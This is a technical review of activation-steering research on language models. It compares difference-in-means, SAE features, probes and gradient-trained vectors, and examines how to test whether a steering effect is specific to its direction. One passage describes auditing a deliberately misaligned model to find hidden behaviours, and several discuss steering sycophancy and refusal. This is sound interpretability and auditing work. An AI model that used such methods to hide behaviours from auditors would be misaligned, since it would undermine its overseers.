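Vectors trained by gradient descent give a better idea of how well steering can work. RePS, for example, trains on pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without, and adjusts the vector until adding it makes the model favour the response with the concept. On AxBench, difference-in-means reaches 33% of the RePS score and the labelled SAE features reach 23%, so the dispute over which of the two steers better is about a difference that is small compared with how far both fall below RePS.

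Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues that gradient-trained vectors steer better than difference-in-means vectors while keeping the quality of the text. He cites as evidence RePS and his companion note, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*. The form is the kind of change made to the activations, such as adding one vector, and the estimator is the procedure that computes the vector. AxBench's comparison of SAE features with difference-in-means keeps the form fixed and varies the estimator.

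Hewitt sees no reason to call averages or SAE features more natural than vectors found by gradient descent, though one might object that gradient descent can find artificial vectors that exploit the model without representing anything. He points out that averages of activations in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and invites anyone who disagrees to define naturalness precisely.

His own experiment nevertheless gives a reason not to rank features by steering score alone. He trained a single vector that steers a model for four different tasks, depending on the strength at which he adds it. This vector would do well on four separate steering tests, yet it would make little sense to call it the model's feature for any of the four tasks. If a better steering vector can be a worse description of the model, an SAE feature that steers less well than a RePS or difference-in-means vector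 may still be more informative.

### Finding concepts that nobody has named

Unlike a supervised baseline, an SAE doesn't need anyone to name a concept in advance, so a researcher can read through the descriptions of its features and find concepts nobody thought to look for. This matters most when researchers want to know whether a model has learned something its developers don't know about. Tests that start from a named concept, such as AxBench, can't measure this advantage.

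Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure starts from tags that users have already chosen and looks for features to match them. It therefore gives up the advantage of finding concepts that no one has named, but its labels are more reliable. There may be a trade-off between finding unexpected features and labeling them reliably, because automatic descriptions of such features are hard to check.

A feature used for discovery doesn't need to be a good steering vector. It could help a researcher identify a concept, and the researcher could then write examples and compute a difference-in-means direction or train a vector with RePS. But the feature's description would have to be right. A misleading label can lower its score somewhat in a steering test, but in a search for unknown concepts it would lead the researcher to the wrong concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also note that an SAE's features aren't guaranteed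 to be a complete list, and cite a paper which found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

SAEs also have alternatives as tools for discovery. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own neurons are as sparse a set of features as an SAE's. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, researchers could look for unnamed concepts directly in the neurons, without training a second network.

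A suitable test would be to hide something in a model and see which methods find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of this kind, in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. The paper's tool consists of two language models, one that turns an activation into a written description and one that rebuilds the activation from the description. It needs no list of concepts. Agents with the tool did better than the baselines, and some succeeded without access to the data used to make the model misaligned.

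To measure what SAEs add, one could give several groups of agents the same budget to find hidden behaviours in a model. One group would have an SAE, another would have only the model's neurons, and a third would have to guess concepts and test each guess with difference-in-means. Each group's score would be the number of hidden behaviours it identified, minus a penalty for false reports, and training the SAE would count toward the budget. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, so the neuron group would be a serious competitor.

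A drawback of planted behaviours is that the people who planted them could name them. An SAE might do well at finding such behaviours and still miss concepts that people have no word for. To test for those, a researcher could take the concepts that only the SAE group reported, use each one to predict the model's answers to new prompts, and count how many predictions are correct.

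## Why a direction that detects a concept may not steer it

A direction detects a concept if activations shift along it when the concept is present. It steers if later layers respond when activations are moved along it. The AxBench probes were good at detection and bad at steering, partly because a probe's weights also cancel noise, so its direction can differ from the one along which the concept shifts activations. Difference-in-means directions and decoder vectors can also fail to steer, because they describe how activations vary, and later layers may not use that variation.

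### Correlation without influence

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example. Suppose an activation has two coordinates that hold the same number on all ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. Either coordinate detects the number perfectly. A probe on the first would predict that raising that coordinate by 1 raises the output by 1, but the output doesn't change. Testing the probe on ordinary text can't show the mistake, because the two coordinates never differ there.

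They also prove a general version. Let F(h) be the model's output for activation h, let h₁ be one activation in a dataset, and let u be a direction of length 1 at right angles to every difference between activations in that dataset. Then the function

G(h) = F(h) + k u·(h − h₁)

agrees with F on the whole dataset for any number k, yet a push along u changes G by k more per unit than it changes F. So no score computed only from the dataset's activations and outputs can determine the effect of such a push, or even its sign. The result matters most for small datasets. Guo and colleagues grouped their test prompts into sets of at most eleven, and nearly all of a typical steering push lay outside the directions in which a set varied.

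The model's gradient supplies the missing information, at least for small pushes. Guo and colleagues tested this on four models and eleven tasks by removing single SAE features. The gradient correctly predicted whether the right answer would become more or less likely in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for a linear probe. The probe did worse than a coin flip because predictions of no change counted as errors. Some of its failures also came from using only the last token, where many of the features were never active.

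In one example, Gemma gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical method had ranked first barely changed this. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, although the change to the activations was only a quarter as large. (The researchers picked this example after seeing the overall results.)

The effect of steering can also fade in later layers. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering with probe weights at one layer shifted the activations there, but the shift disappeared within a few layers. Steering at a range of layers made the shift last through to the output. When steering at a single layer fails, the reason may therefore be only that later layers undid the shift.

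### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the model's input, from output features, which mainly influence the tokens it produces. They tell the two apart by passing a feature's decoder vector through the model's final layer, a technique called the logit lens, and listing the 20 tokens the feature promotes most.

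The input score uses texts on which the feature is strongly active. It is the share of the most strongly activating tokens that also appear in the list. The output score requires an intervention. The researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's value by ten times the highest value of any feature. They then take the listed token that the model now ranks highest and compute

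(1 − r/V)p

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is this quantity minus its value without steering. For a token near the top of a vocabulary of about 256,000, the factor in brackets is almost 1, so the score is roughly the probability that the token gained.

A feature at layer 8 of the smaller Gemma 2, which is active on words like "primary", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for words like "hair". Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model continue "She saw a" with a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

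The first feature has a different effect from the one its label suggests. If it represents that the current word is "primary", then "school" is a sensible next word. Some features with high scores of both kinds behave similarly. One whose top token is "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. A test that looks only for the concept's own words in the output would miss effects like these.

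Arad and colleagues scored 100 features per layer in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and features in between scored low on both. These middle features may still be good detectors, because the input score depends on a match between the words that activate a feature and the words it promotes. A feature for an abstract topic can therefore detect the topic well and still score zero.

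Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in a short steered text from 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Random subsets of the same size did not produce a similar gain. However, part of this gain is expected, because the filter and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

AxBench is a more independent test because a language model judges the text. The table shows steering scores for SAE features in the 9-billion-parameter model.

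| Features | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Published AxBench score | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain from filtering, but they are comparing their filtered features with the published scores. Compared with their own rerun of the unfiltered features, the gain is 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, even the unfiltered features score more than twice the published result for difference-in-means, so the rerun and the published baselines aren't on the same scale.

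The researchers suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the higher scores. Another likely cause is the order of averaging. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's three ratings, while Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over a concept's five answers and then took the harmonic mean. Suppose two answers get ratings of (0, 2, 2) and (2, 0, 2). AxBench would give both a score of 0, but the averaged ratings are (1, 1, 2), whose harmonic mean is 1.2. Averaging first can raise a score but never lower it. As in the Stack Exchange experiment, the filter also drops concepts that count toward the published baselines' scores.

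Filtering by output score still gave better results than the rerun at both layers, which supports the view that many SAE features in AxBench failed because they were the wrong kind for steering. However, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found that choosing features by their effect on the model's token confidence gave higher steering scores than choosing them by output score on all three models tested.

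### Choosing features before steering

Computing an output score takes one steered run of the model per feature. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, asked whether the SAE's weights alone could predict how strongly a feature must be steered. For features related to refusal, they measured the smallest steering strength that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. They compared this strength with the average cosine similarity between the feature's decoder vector and the 50 nearest decoder vectors, which measures how crowded the feature's surroundings are.

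In three of the four models, features in more crowded surroundings tended to need weaker pushes. The rank correlation between crowding and the required strength was −0.546 at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. It was −0.288 at the same layer of the smaller model and −0.188 at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-8B, crowding did not predict the order of required strengths among features that responded. Even in Gemma, crowding predicted only this order and explained almost none of the variation in the strengths themselves.

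Khan and colleagues attribute the correlation to overlap between feature directions, which means that a push along one feature also pushes along its neighbours. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features. But the neighbours belong to the SAE, and deleting them from its dictionary wouldn't change what the push does to the model. Having many close neighbours is better understood as a sign that the decoder vector points into a region that matters for refusal. An easily steered feature may therefore owe its effect to a nearby direction, which is a reason to doubt that it is the model's feature for refusal.

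Many methods steer with a hundred or more SAE features at once, choosing those whose activity differs most between positive and negative examples. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested this choice by keeping the 50 top-ranked features and replacing the next 50 with a random draw from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 resulting sets steered better than the original top 100. A few would probably do so by chance, so this is weak evidence unless the same sets also steer better on new prompts. Stronger evidence is that adding more top-ranked features did not keep improving the results and sometimes made them worse.

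One proposed remedy is to replace some lower-ranked features with close neighbours of the highest-ranked ones. The largest gain was in making Llama 2 7B less toxic, with the success rate rising from 80.80% to 85.30%. Most gains were much smaller. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the same method raised the rate from 73.77% to 73.79%.

Selecting features by gradient addresses the problem more directly. Guo and colleagues chose up to ten features per task this way. For every model and task, removing these features had a larger average effect on new prompts than removing features chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights. The experiment only tested removal, so gradient selection may not have the same advantage for strong steering. Guo and colleagues found the gradient usually stopped being accurate at five times a feature's maximum activation.

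### When difference-in-means fails to steer

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. The model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. The paper reports that difference-in-means separated the two groups of questions perfectly, but it describes measuring separation with a linear probe on the same activations, so the perfect score may be the probe's. Steering along the difference-in-means direction made the model refuse less often and make up more answers.

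This is consistent with Belrose's proof that adding the difference-in-means direction raises every linear quantity that predicts the labels, because refusal was not such a quantity here. Galeone and colleagues computed a refusal direction from the model's output weights, as the difference between the weights for tokens that open refusals and those for tokens that open ordinary answers. Its cosine similarity with the difference-in-means direction was −0.06, so activations for invented things such as Norlandia were, on average, slightly lower along the refusal direction than those for real things.

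An SAE feature in the same model was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by up to 50 times did not change the refusals. The refusal direction, in contrast, was a mediocre detector, with an AUROC of about 0.7. A mixture of this direction and a detection direction, also taken from the output weights, raised refusals from 40% to 73% on obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% on plausible ones. Each group had only 30 questions. A comparison of different mixtures used 20 invented names, too few to show which direction contributed more to the effect.

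Sometimes the same direction both detects a concept and steers it. When asked for JSON, a data format, the same model always wrapped it in formatting marks. One direction from the output weights separated wrapped answers from unwrapped ones, and adding it removed the marks every time. None of 100 random directions did so.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu et al., 2026) studies prompts in which the developer's system instruction contradicts the user's, for example by demanding JSON when the user wants plain prose. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system instruction in only about 10% of these conflicts. The researchers tried to predict which instruction the model would follow from its activations just before it answered. They used three kinds of direction and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes.

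| Direction | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.92 |
| Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) | 0.97 |

A classifier that knew only the type of conflict and the wording of the prompt reached 0.80, so difference-in-means added almost nothing to that.

The steering test used four conflicts, each with the two demands assigned both ways round, and 768 answers per setting. The measure was the share of coherent answers that followed the system instruction. Excluding incoherent answers mattered because in one setting 98.3% of the answers were repetition loops, yet the automatic checkers credited 27.6% with following the system instruction. Without steering, the share was 0.132. The direction Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), which separated the outcomes best on these four conflicts too, raised it only to 0.156. The average of four logistic regression probes, one per conflict, raised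 it to 0.530.

The researchers call the first of these directions "IID mass-mean", but "mass-mean" usually refers to plain difference-in-means, which they did not use for steering. The score of 0.156 therefore measures a classifier that corrects for covariance, not the difference-in-means baseline. By the argument about filters and patterns, such a direction should steer poorly. Surprisingly, the average of the probes steered well, even though the probes are also classifiers.

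Averaging may help by cancelling what is specific to each conflict. Suppose each probe direction is the sum of a shared part and an equally long part of its own, with all these parts at right angles to one another. Each probe then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the shared part, and the average of four probes has 0.89. Consistent with this, each single probe reached only 0.11 to 0.26 at a strength where the average reached 0.395. A probe trained on all four conflicts together pointed in a similar direction to the average but also steered less well. Balp-Straffon and colleagues attribute its weaker steering to the conflicts with the largest differences in activation, which dominated the joint probe. Even the average failed in two of the eight combinations of conflict and assignment.

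Liu and colleagues compared plain difference-in-means with linear probes on three steering tasks in each of two models. The probe had the higher success rate in four of the six comparisons, including all three in Llama 2 7B, although some of the gaps were small. The advantage that difference-in-means had in the truth experiments and in AxBench therefore doesn't always hold. The sets of SAE features, before neighbours were added, beat plain difference-in-means in 20 of 24 comparisons. Labelled examples determined which features went into each set and how they were weighted, so these comparisons are closer to a test of difference-in-means filtered through an SAE than to a test of single learned features.

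### Steering when the answer is unreadable

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) expected steering to fail wherever the answer could not be read from the model's intermediate activations. He tested 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving a word's plural, in six models. He steered with function vectors, which were difference-in-means directions computed from 15 prompts with worked examples of the task and 15 without. He tested whether the answer was readable by applying the logit lens at each layer of the unsteered model and checking if the right token was among the top ten.

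At a threshold of 10% accuracy for both measures, steering worked and the answer was readable in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model. In ten others, steering worked even though the answer was unreadable at every layer. For capitals in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, steering reached an accuracy of 0.880, while the logit lens never exceeded 0.056. In only three combinations was the answer readable but steering failed, and in the remaining one both failed.

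Nadaf's explanation is that the vector acts as an instruction, which later layers carry out. It works best when added at an early layer. Even vectors with steering accuracies above 0.90 mostly promoted meaningless fragments when he passed them through the logit lens. In five of the ten cases, a small nonlinear network trained on the activations could predict the answer, so the activations contained the information in a form the logit lens couldn't read.

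However, the lens measure is stricter than the steering measure. It counted only the answer's first token in the next position, while steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, usually five. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own next-token probabilities. For capitals, the lens reading stayed at or below 0.078 even with steering, which suggests that many successful outputs began with some other token. This difference in scoring may therefore explain some of the gap.

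The experiment also tested whether the answer was readable, not whether the function vector itself detected the task well. Output features and Galeone and colleagues' refusal direction come closer to being directions that steer but detect poorly. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) is partial evidence on the other side, since it uses the logit lens's accuracy at each layer to predict where steering will work.

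### Which test for which use

If most directions that detect a concept well fail to steer it, failing a steering test is only weak evidence that a direction is a bad detector. Suppose 90% of good detectors and 95% of bad ones fail the test. A failure then multiplies the odds that a direction is a bad detector by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The true rates depend on the layer and the method, but Arad and colleagues' results for early layers suggest that failure is common even among features that respond reliably to particular words.

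A failed steering test is better evidence that a direction doesn't control the output if the experimenter has ruled out simpler explanations. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) found that directions which detect empathy gave at most partial control over how empathetic the output was. The study added and removed the directions at all layers, to avoid intervening too locally, and checked failures against positive controls. These checks make it more plausible that the directions lack influence over the output, even though they can detect empathy.

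The relevant test for a direction that monitors a model's activations for a concept is how well it detects the concept in new texts, including near misses and a realistic share of negatives. Steering results are irrelevant to this use. A direction used for control has to steer the model on new prompts without ruining the text, however well it detects the concept. Gradients and output scores can shorten the list of candidates, but they don't replace the steering test. An SAE feature used for both purposes needs both tests and two descriptions, one of the texts that activate it and one of its effect on the output. The claim that the model itself uses a direction needs a removal or patching test instead.

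## Whether the effect is specific to the direction

Steering a model strongly enough in any direction changes its output. To attribute a change to one direction, researchers therefore also have to steer along other directions, called controls, and show that these have less effect. The strength of this evidence depends on which controls they choose and how strongly they steer along each.

### Why large pushes change the output anyway

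A model rescales each activation to a standard length before every attention and feed-forward layer. If an experimenter adds a vector ten times as long as the activation and at right angles to it, the rescaling shrinks the original activation to about a tenth of its usual length. The later layers then receive only a weak signal from the prompt.

Damage from a push can look like the intended effect. Suppose a model gives the sycophantic answer to 80% of two-choice questions. Any push that makes its choices more random moves this rate toward 50%, which looks like a reduction in sycophancy. A disturbed model may also revert to a default behavior, as some of the larger Qwen models did when random pushes made them drift toward English. Srivastav concludes that one should judge specificity against the model's background sensitivity to pushes, rather than expect random pushes to have no effect.

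### The random vector of equal length

The standard control is a random vector of the same length as the tested one. Turner and colleagues ran this control on GPT-2-XL for an anger vector computed from the prompts "Anger" and "Calm". At a steering strength of 1, the random vector had no visible effect on the text. But the anger vector needed a strength of 10, which made it nearly ten times as long as the activations. A random vector of that length noticeably shifted the outputs, though they stayed about as coherent as before.

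They also measured how much each vector changed the next-token probabilities. The random vector changed them more than the anger vector, which they took as a sign that the anger vector is more targeted. That interpretation seems reasonable, but the result also means that two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts. A vector computed from typed gibberish disrupted the text at a length where the random vector had almost no effect.

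Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the control on six models in *The Confidence Manifold*. They trained a direction to separate correct from incorrect answers to 200 questions about common misconceptions, then steered along it on 617 other questions. The strongest steering added a vector about a quarter as long as a typical activation. The table shows how many percentage points lower the error rate was at a steering strength of 5 than at −5.

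| Model | Correctness direction | Random direction | Random direction made perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

In five models the correctness direction clearly had the largest effect. In Gemma, both controls changed the error rate more than the correctness direction did, but in the opposite direction. Cho and colleagues define specificity as the first column minus the last, which gives Gemma 7.3 points, the third-best result of the six. This isn't a sensible way to score a random control, because the sign of a random vector is arbitrary. If they had drawn the negative of that vector, its effect would probably have been near +4.5, and Gemma's specificity would have been about −1.7. The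 correctness direction's effect in Gemma, 2.8 points, is also no larger than one standard error with 617 questions, if the two error rates are treated as independent.

The two controls are almost the same. For the last column, Cho and colleagues removed the random vector's component along the correctness direction, but that component was already very small. The squares of a unit vector's cosines with d perpendicular directions add up to 1. For a random vector, these squares all have the same average, 1/d, so a typical cosine is about 1/√d. For Qwen2 7B, whose activations have 3,584 entries, that is 0.017, so removing the component turns the vector by about one degree. The last two columns still differ by up to 1.4 points, which gives an idea of how noisy the measure is.

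A random control vector of the same length as the tested vector moves the activation less than 2% as far along the tested direction. Outperforming this control therefore shows only that the tested direction works better than one almost perpendicular to it. There may be many other directions, at 30 or 60 degrees to the tested one, that would work nearly as well.

One random vector is also too few. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the model OLMo toward and away from "social" events in stories. At a strength of 16, the tested direction raised the measure by 17.1 percentage points compared with no steering and lowered it by 24.4 when reversed. The single random direction lowered it by 6.6 points at the same strength, about a quarter of the reversed direction's effect, and by 7.8 at a strength of 32. Without more random draws, one can't tell whether these drops are typical. *What Does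 Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors and reports the average and range of the results. Its main effect, in standardised units, varied only from 4.84 to 5.06 depending on the draw.

### Equal length is not equal dose

A fairer comparison would push along each direction until it disturbs the model equally. One way to measure the disturbance is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after steering,

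KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log (p(y) / q(y))

where p(y) is the probability of token y without steering and q(y) its probability with steering. If the unsteered model is evenly split between two words and steering makes the split 71 to 29, the divergence is about 0.1.

For a small push of strength c along a direction v of length 1, the divergence is approximately

κ ≈ ½c² vᵀFv

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to a small movement in each direction. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives it for a middle layer from how the final activation responds to a small change at the steered layer and how the next-token probabilities respond to a change in the final activation.

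Suppose activations have two dimensions and F has 0.08 and 0.0002 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A push of length 5 along the first coordinate then gives a divergence of ½ × 25 × 0.08 = 1, while the same push along the second gives 0.0025. To reach 0.1, one needs a push of length 1.6 along the first coordinate and 32 along the second. (The formula is only reliable for small pushes, so the larger values are rough.)

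Real models are even more uneven. Wang and colleagues found that sensitivity in the smallest GPT-2 was concentrated in a small set of directions, numbering 2 to 17% of the dimensions depending on the layer. The largest and smallest sensitivities differed by a factor of about ten million, so by the formula the least sensitive direction needs a push about 3,200 times as long as the most sensitive one does. An equal-length control can therefore get a dose that is much too weak or much too strong. In the GPT-2-XL experiment the control got the stronger dose, so its failure to produce anger is better evidence that the effect is specific to the direction.

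Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, matched the doses. They measured the divergence over 16 tokens on neutral prompts unrelated to the tested behaviour, and adjusted each direction's strength until it fell between 0.09 and 0.11. They never used the behaviour itself to set the strength. If g is the gradient of the behaviour score, the expected effect at a fixed dose is

Δs ≈ √(2κ) (g·v) / √(vᵀFv)

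A direction scores well if it changes the target behaviour a lot relative to how much it disturbs other behaviour. The choice of neutral prompts matters because a direction that hardly affects them is applied more strongly.

### Three kinds of control direction

Luo and colleagues tested a difference-in-means direction meant to reduce sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. Their score was the logit of the non-sycophantic answer minus the logit of the sycophantic one (logits are the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities). They compared the direction with 960 steered controls, 320 of each of three kinds.

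- Random directions keep nothing of the tested direction except the dose.
- Principal-component controls are random mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations vary most. They test whether any push within the model's usual range of variation would do.
- Sign-randomised controls use the same pairs of examples as the tested direction. For each pair, a coin toss decides which example counts as positive, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

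To pass, the tested direction had to beat all three families on both the average effect over 128 test items and the seventh-smallest effect, which is close to the fifth percentile. Luo and colleagues included the second measure so that a direction couldn't pass by helping on average while making some items much worse. They fixed this rule before they saw the results.

If k of the 320 controls do at least as well as the tested direction, the p-value is (1 + k)/321. A correction for testing three families multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one, and every corrected value must be below 0.01. With 100 controls per family, even a direction that beat them all would have had a corrected p-value of 3/101, or about 0.03, which is above the threshold.

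### Results on Qwen3-14B

The tested direction raised the average score by 4.23. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the controls' cosine similarities with the tested direction.

| Controls | 95th percentile of effect | Controls that beat the tested direction | Spread of cosines | Cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Principal-component | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
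| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The direction passed the test on average effect against the random and principal-component controls but failed against the sign-randomised controls, with a corrected p-value of 0.016. Four of the sign-randomised controls had a larger average effect than the direction. It would have passed if only two had.

Random directions had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5% of the tested direction's 4.23. They pointed toward the tested direction as often as away from it, so their effects would have cancelled if the model responded linearly. The average must therefore come from the disturbance itself. Subtracting it from 4.23 doesn't give the part of the effect that is specific to the direction. If every push added 1.12 and the direction contributed the other 3.11, reversing the direction should have given −3.11 + 1.12 = −1.99. Luo and colleagues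 measured −3.90, which is almost a full reversal, so the effect clearly depends on the direction.

They then grouped all 960 controls by their cosine with the tested direction.

| Average cosine | −0.88 | −0.49 | −0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 1 (tested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the tested effect | −80% | −17% | 26% | 29% | 54% | 73% | 85% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

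The effect rises steadily with the cosine, but most of the rise comes at low cosines. Directions with a cosine of about 0.30 to the tested direction, an angle of more than 70 degrees, gave 73% of its effect. The experiment therefore shows that the model responds to something in this part of the space, but not that the tested direction is the right one. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector barely changes its effect.

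Matching the dose may explain part of this early rise. Suppose a direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the tested direction, and the part of it orthogonal to the tested direction has only a tenth of that direction's sensitivity, vᵀFv. Ignoring interactions between the two parts, its own sensitivity is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.1 = 0.18 times the tested direction's. A push along it can then be 2.35 times as long for the same dose, so it goes 0.3 × 2.35 = 0.71 times as far along the tested direction, compared with 0.3 times as far at equal length. The 73% is for equal doses, and equal lengths might well give a steeper contrast between the tested direction and its neighbours.

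### Why shuffled labels leave the direction in place

Randomising the sign of each pair's difference does not reliably remove the concept and leave only the side effects of the method. A quarter of the sign-randomised controls had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the tested direction, and the four that beat it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

To see why, write dᵢ for the difference between the two activations in pair i. With n pairs, the tested direction u is the average of the dᵢ, rescaled to length 1. A sign-randomised control is

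v′ = (ε₁d₁ + ε₂d₂ + … + εₙdₙ) / n

where each ε is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The component of v′ along u is the average of the numbers εᵢ(dᵢ·u). Independent random signs mostly cancel, but not entirely, and they leave a typical value of rms(dᵢ·u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over all pairs. The length of v′ shrinks in the same way, to about rms(|dᵢ|)/√n. Dividing one by the other cancels √n and gives the typical size of the cosine,

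A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(|dᵢ|)

Suppose there are 100 pairs, and each difference consists of a shared part of length 3 and an unrelated part of length 4 at right angles to it. Each difference then has length 5. After the coin tosses, the component along the shared direction typically has size 3/10 = 0.3 and the whole vector has length about 5/10 = 0.5, so the cosine is typically about 0.6 or −0.6. When the researchers scale the control up to the standard dose, they scale up the shared part too. Using 10,000 pairs would make both lengths ten times smaller but leave the size of the cosine at 0.6.

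For the direction against sycophancy, the formula predicts a spread of 0.606, and the measured spread was 0.577. Luo and colleagues checked the formula on 21 combinations of contrast set and layer from two related series of Qwen models. The simulated spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and the formula's predictions were off by 0.075 on average.

This makes sign randomisation a strange control, because it gets harder to beat as the contrast set improves. If every pair differed in exactly the same way, every control would be either the tested direction or its exact reverse. About half of the controls would tie with the tested direction, so that direction could never pass the test.

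Luo and colleagues stress that this overlap doesn't invalidate the p-value. If it makes no difference which example in a pair is labeled positive, the tested direction is a typical member of the family, so the test of that hypothesis is fair. But failing the test is only weak evidence that the direction isn't special, because the controls that did better were close copies of it.

The overlap also changes how to read experiments that report only the average effect of such controls. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested difference-in-means directions for seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, Raj used as controls 20 random directions of equal length, 20 random directions with an equal dose on unrelated prompts, and 20 directions computed from shuffled labels. The tested directions raised the probability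 of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the average effect of each kind of control was close to zero.

Shuffled-label controls should average near zero even if they have strong effects, because they point toward the tested direction as often as away from it. The random controls' average can also hide an effect. Raj steered both toward and away from each behaviour, and counted any movement in the intended direction as a gain. If every disturbance nudges a model toward the same answer, that movement counts as a gain when steering one way and a loss when steering the other, so the two cancel in the average.

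A more informative measure is how often the tested direction beat nearly all of its controls. Raj used the 97.5th percentile of each set of 20 controls as the threshold. The tested directions exceeded it in 96% of combinations for random vectors of equal length and 84% for random vectors with an equal dose, so matching the dose made random controls somewhat harder to beat. For shuffled labels, the figure was 72% overall and only 53% in Llama 3.1 8B.

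### Whether anything can pass

In the full SteerCheck test, the direction against sycophancy also failed against all three families on the measure of its worst effects. Its seventh-smallest effect was −1.5, so it pushed at least seven of the 128 items clearly the wrong way. However, failing this strict test means little if no direction can pass it.

Luo and colleagues therefore ran positive controls on behaviours and models they had chosen in advance. One direction was meant to make the model continue English text in French, and another to make its text less toxic. They used 512 test items and 999 controls per family. The French direction passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but the anti-toxicity direction passed only in DeepSeek. So a direction can pass the test, but these passes were narrow, since none of the three held when a sensitivity analysis slightly relaxed the assumption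 about the random signs.

The positive controls probably also had an easier test, because this time each block of 16 pairs got exactly eight positive and eight negative signs. In the example with 100 pairs, balanced signs would cancel the shared part completely and leave a control perpendicular to the tested direction. Real pairs vary, so some overlap would remain, but likely less than with independent coin tosses. Luo and colleagues caution that their analysis of the overlap doesn't carry over to this design. The French direction's success therefore doesn't show that a good direction could have beaten the controls in the sycophancy experiment.

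Another of their checks suggests that passing the test would have been hard. They built directions with a known cosine to the gradient of the sycophancy score, filling in the rest at random, and asked which would beat the 95th percentile of all three families. Directions with a cosine of 0.20 did so reliably, but those with 0.15 did not. The tested direction's cosine was 0.154, so a direction built to influence the behaviour about as strongly would have failed too.

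The profile of effects by cosine has narrower support than the rest. It covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, and Luo and colleagues thought of it only after seeing the main results. They observed the cosines instead of setting them, and the groups mix three kinds of control that differ in other ways. (Their tests on new data, with users who are right instead of wrong, and on free text gave mixed results.)

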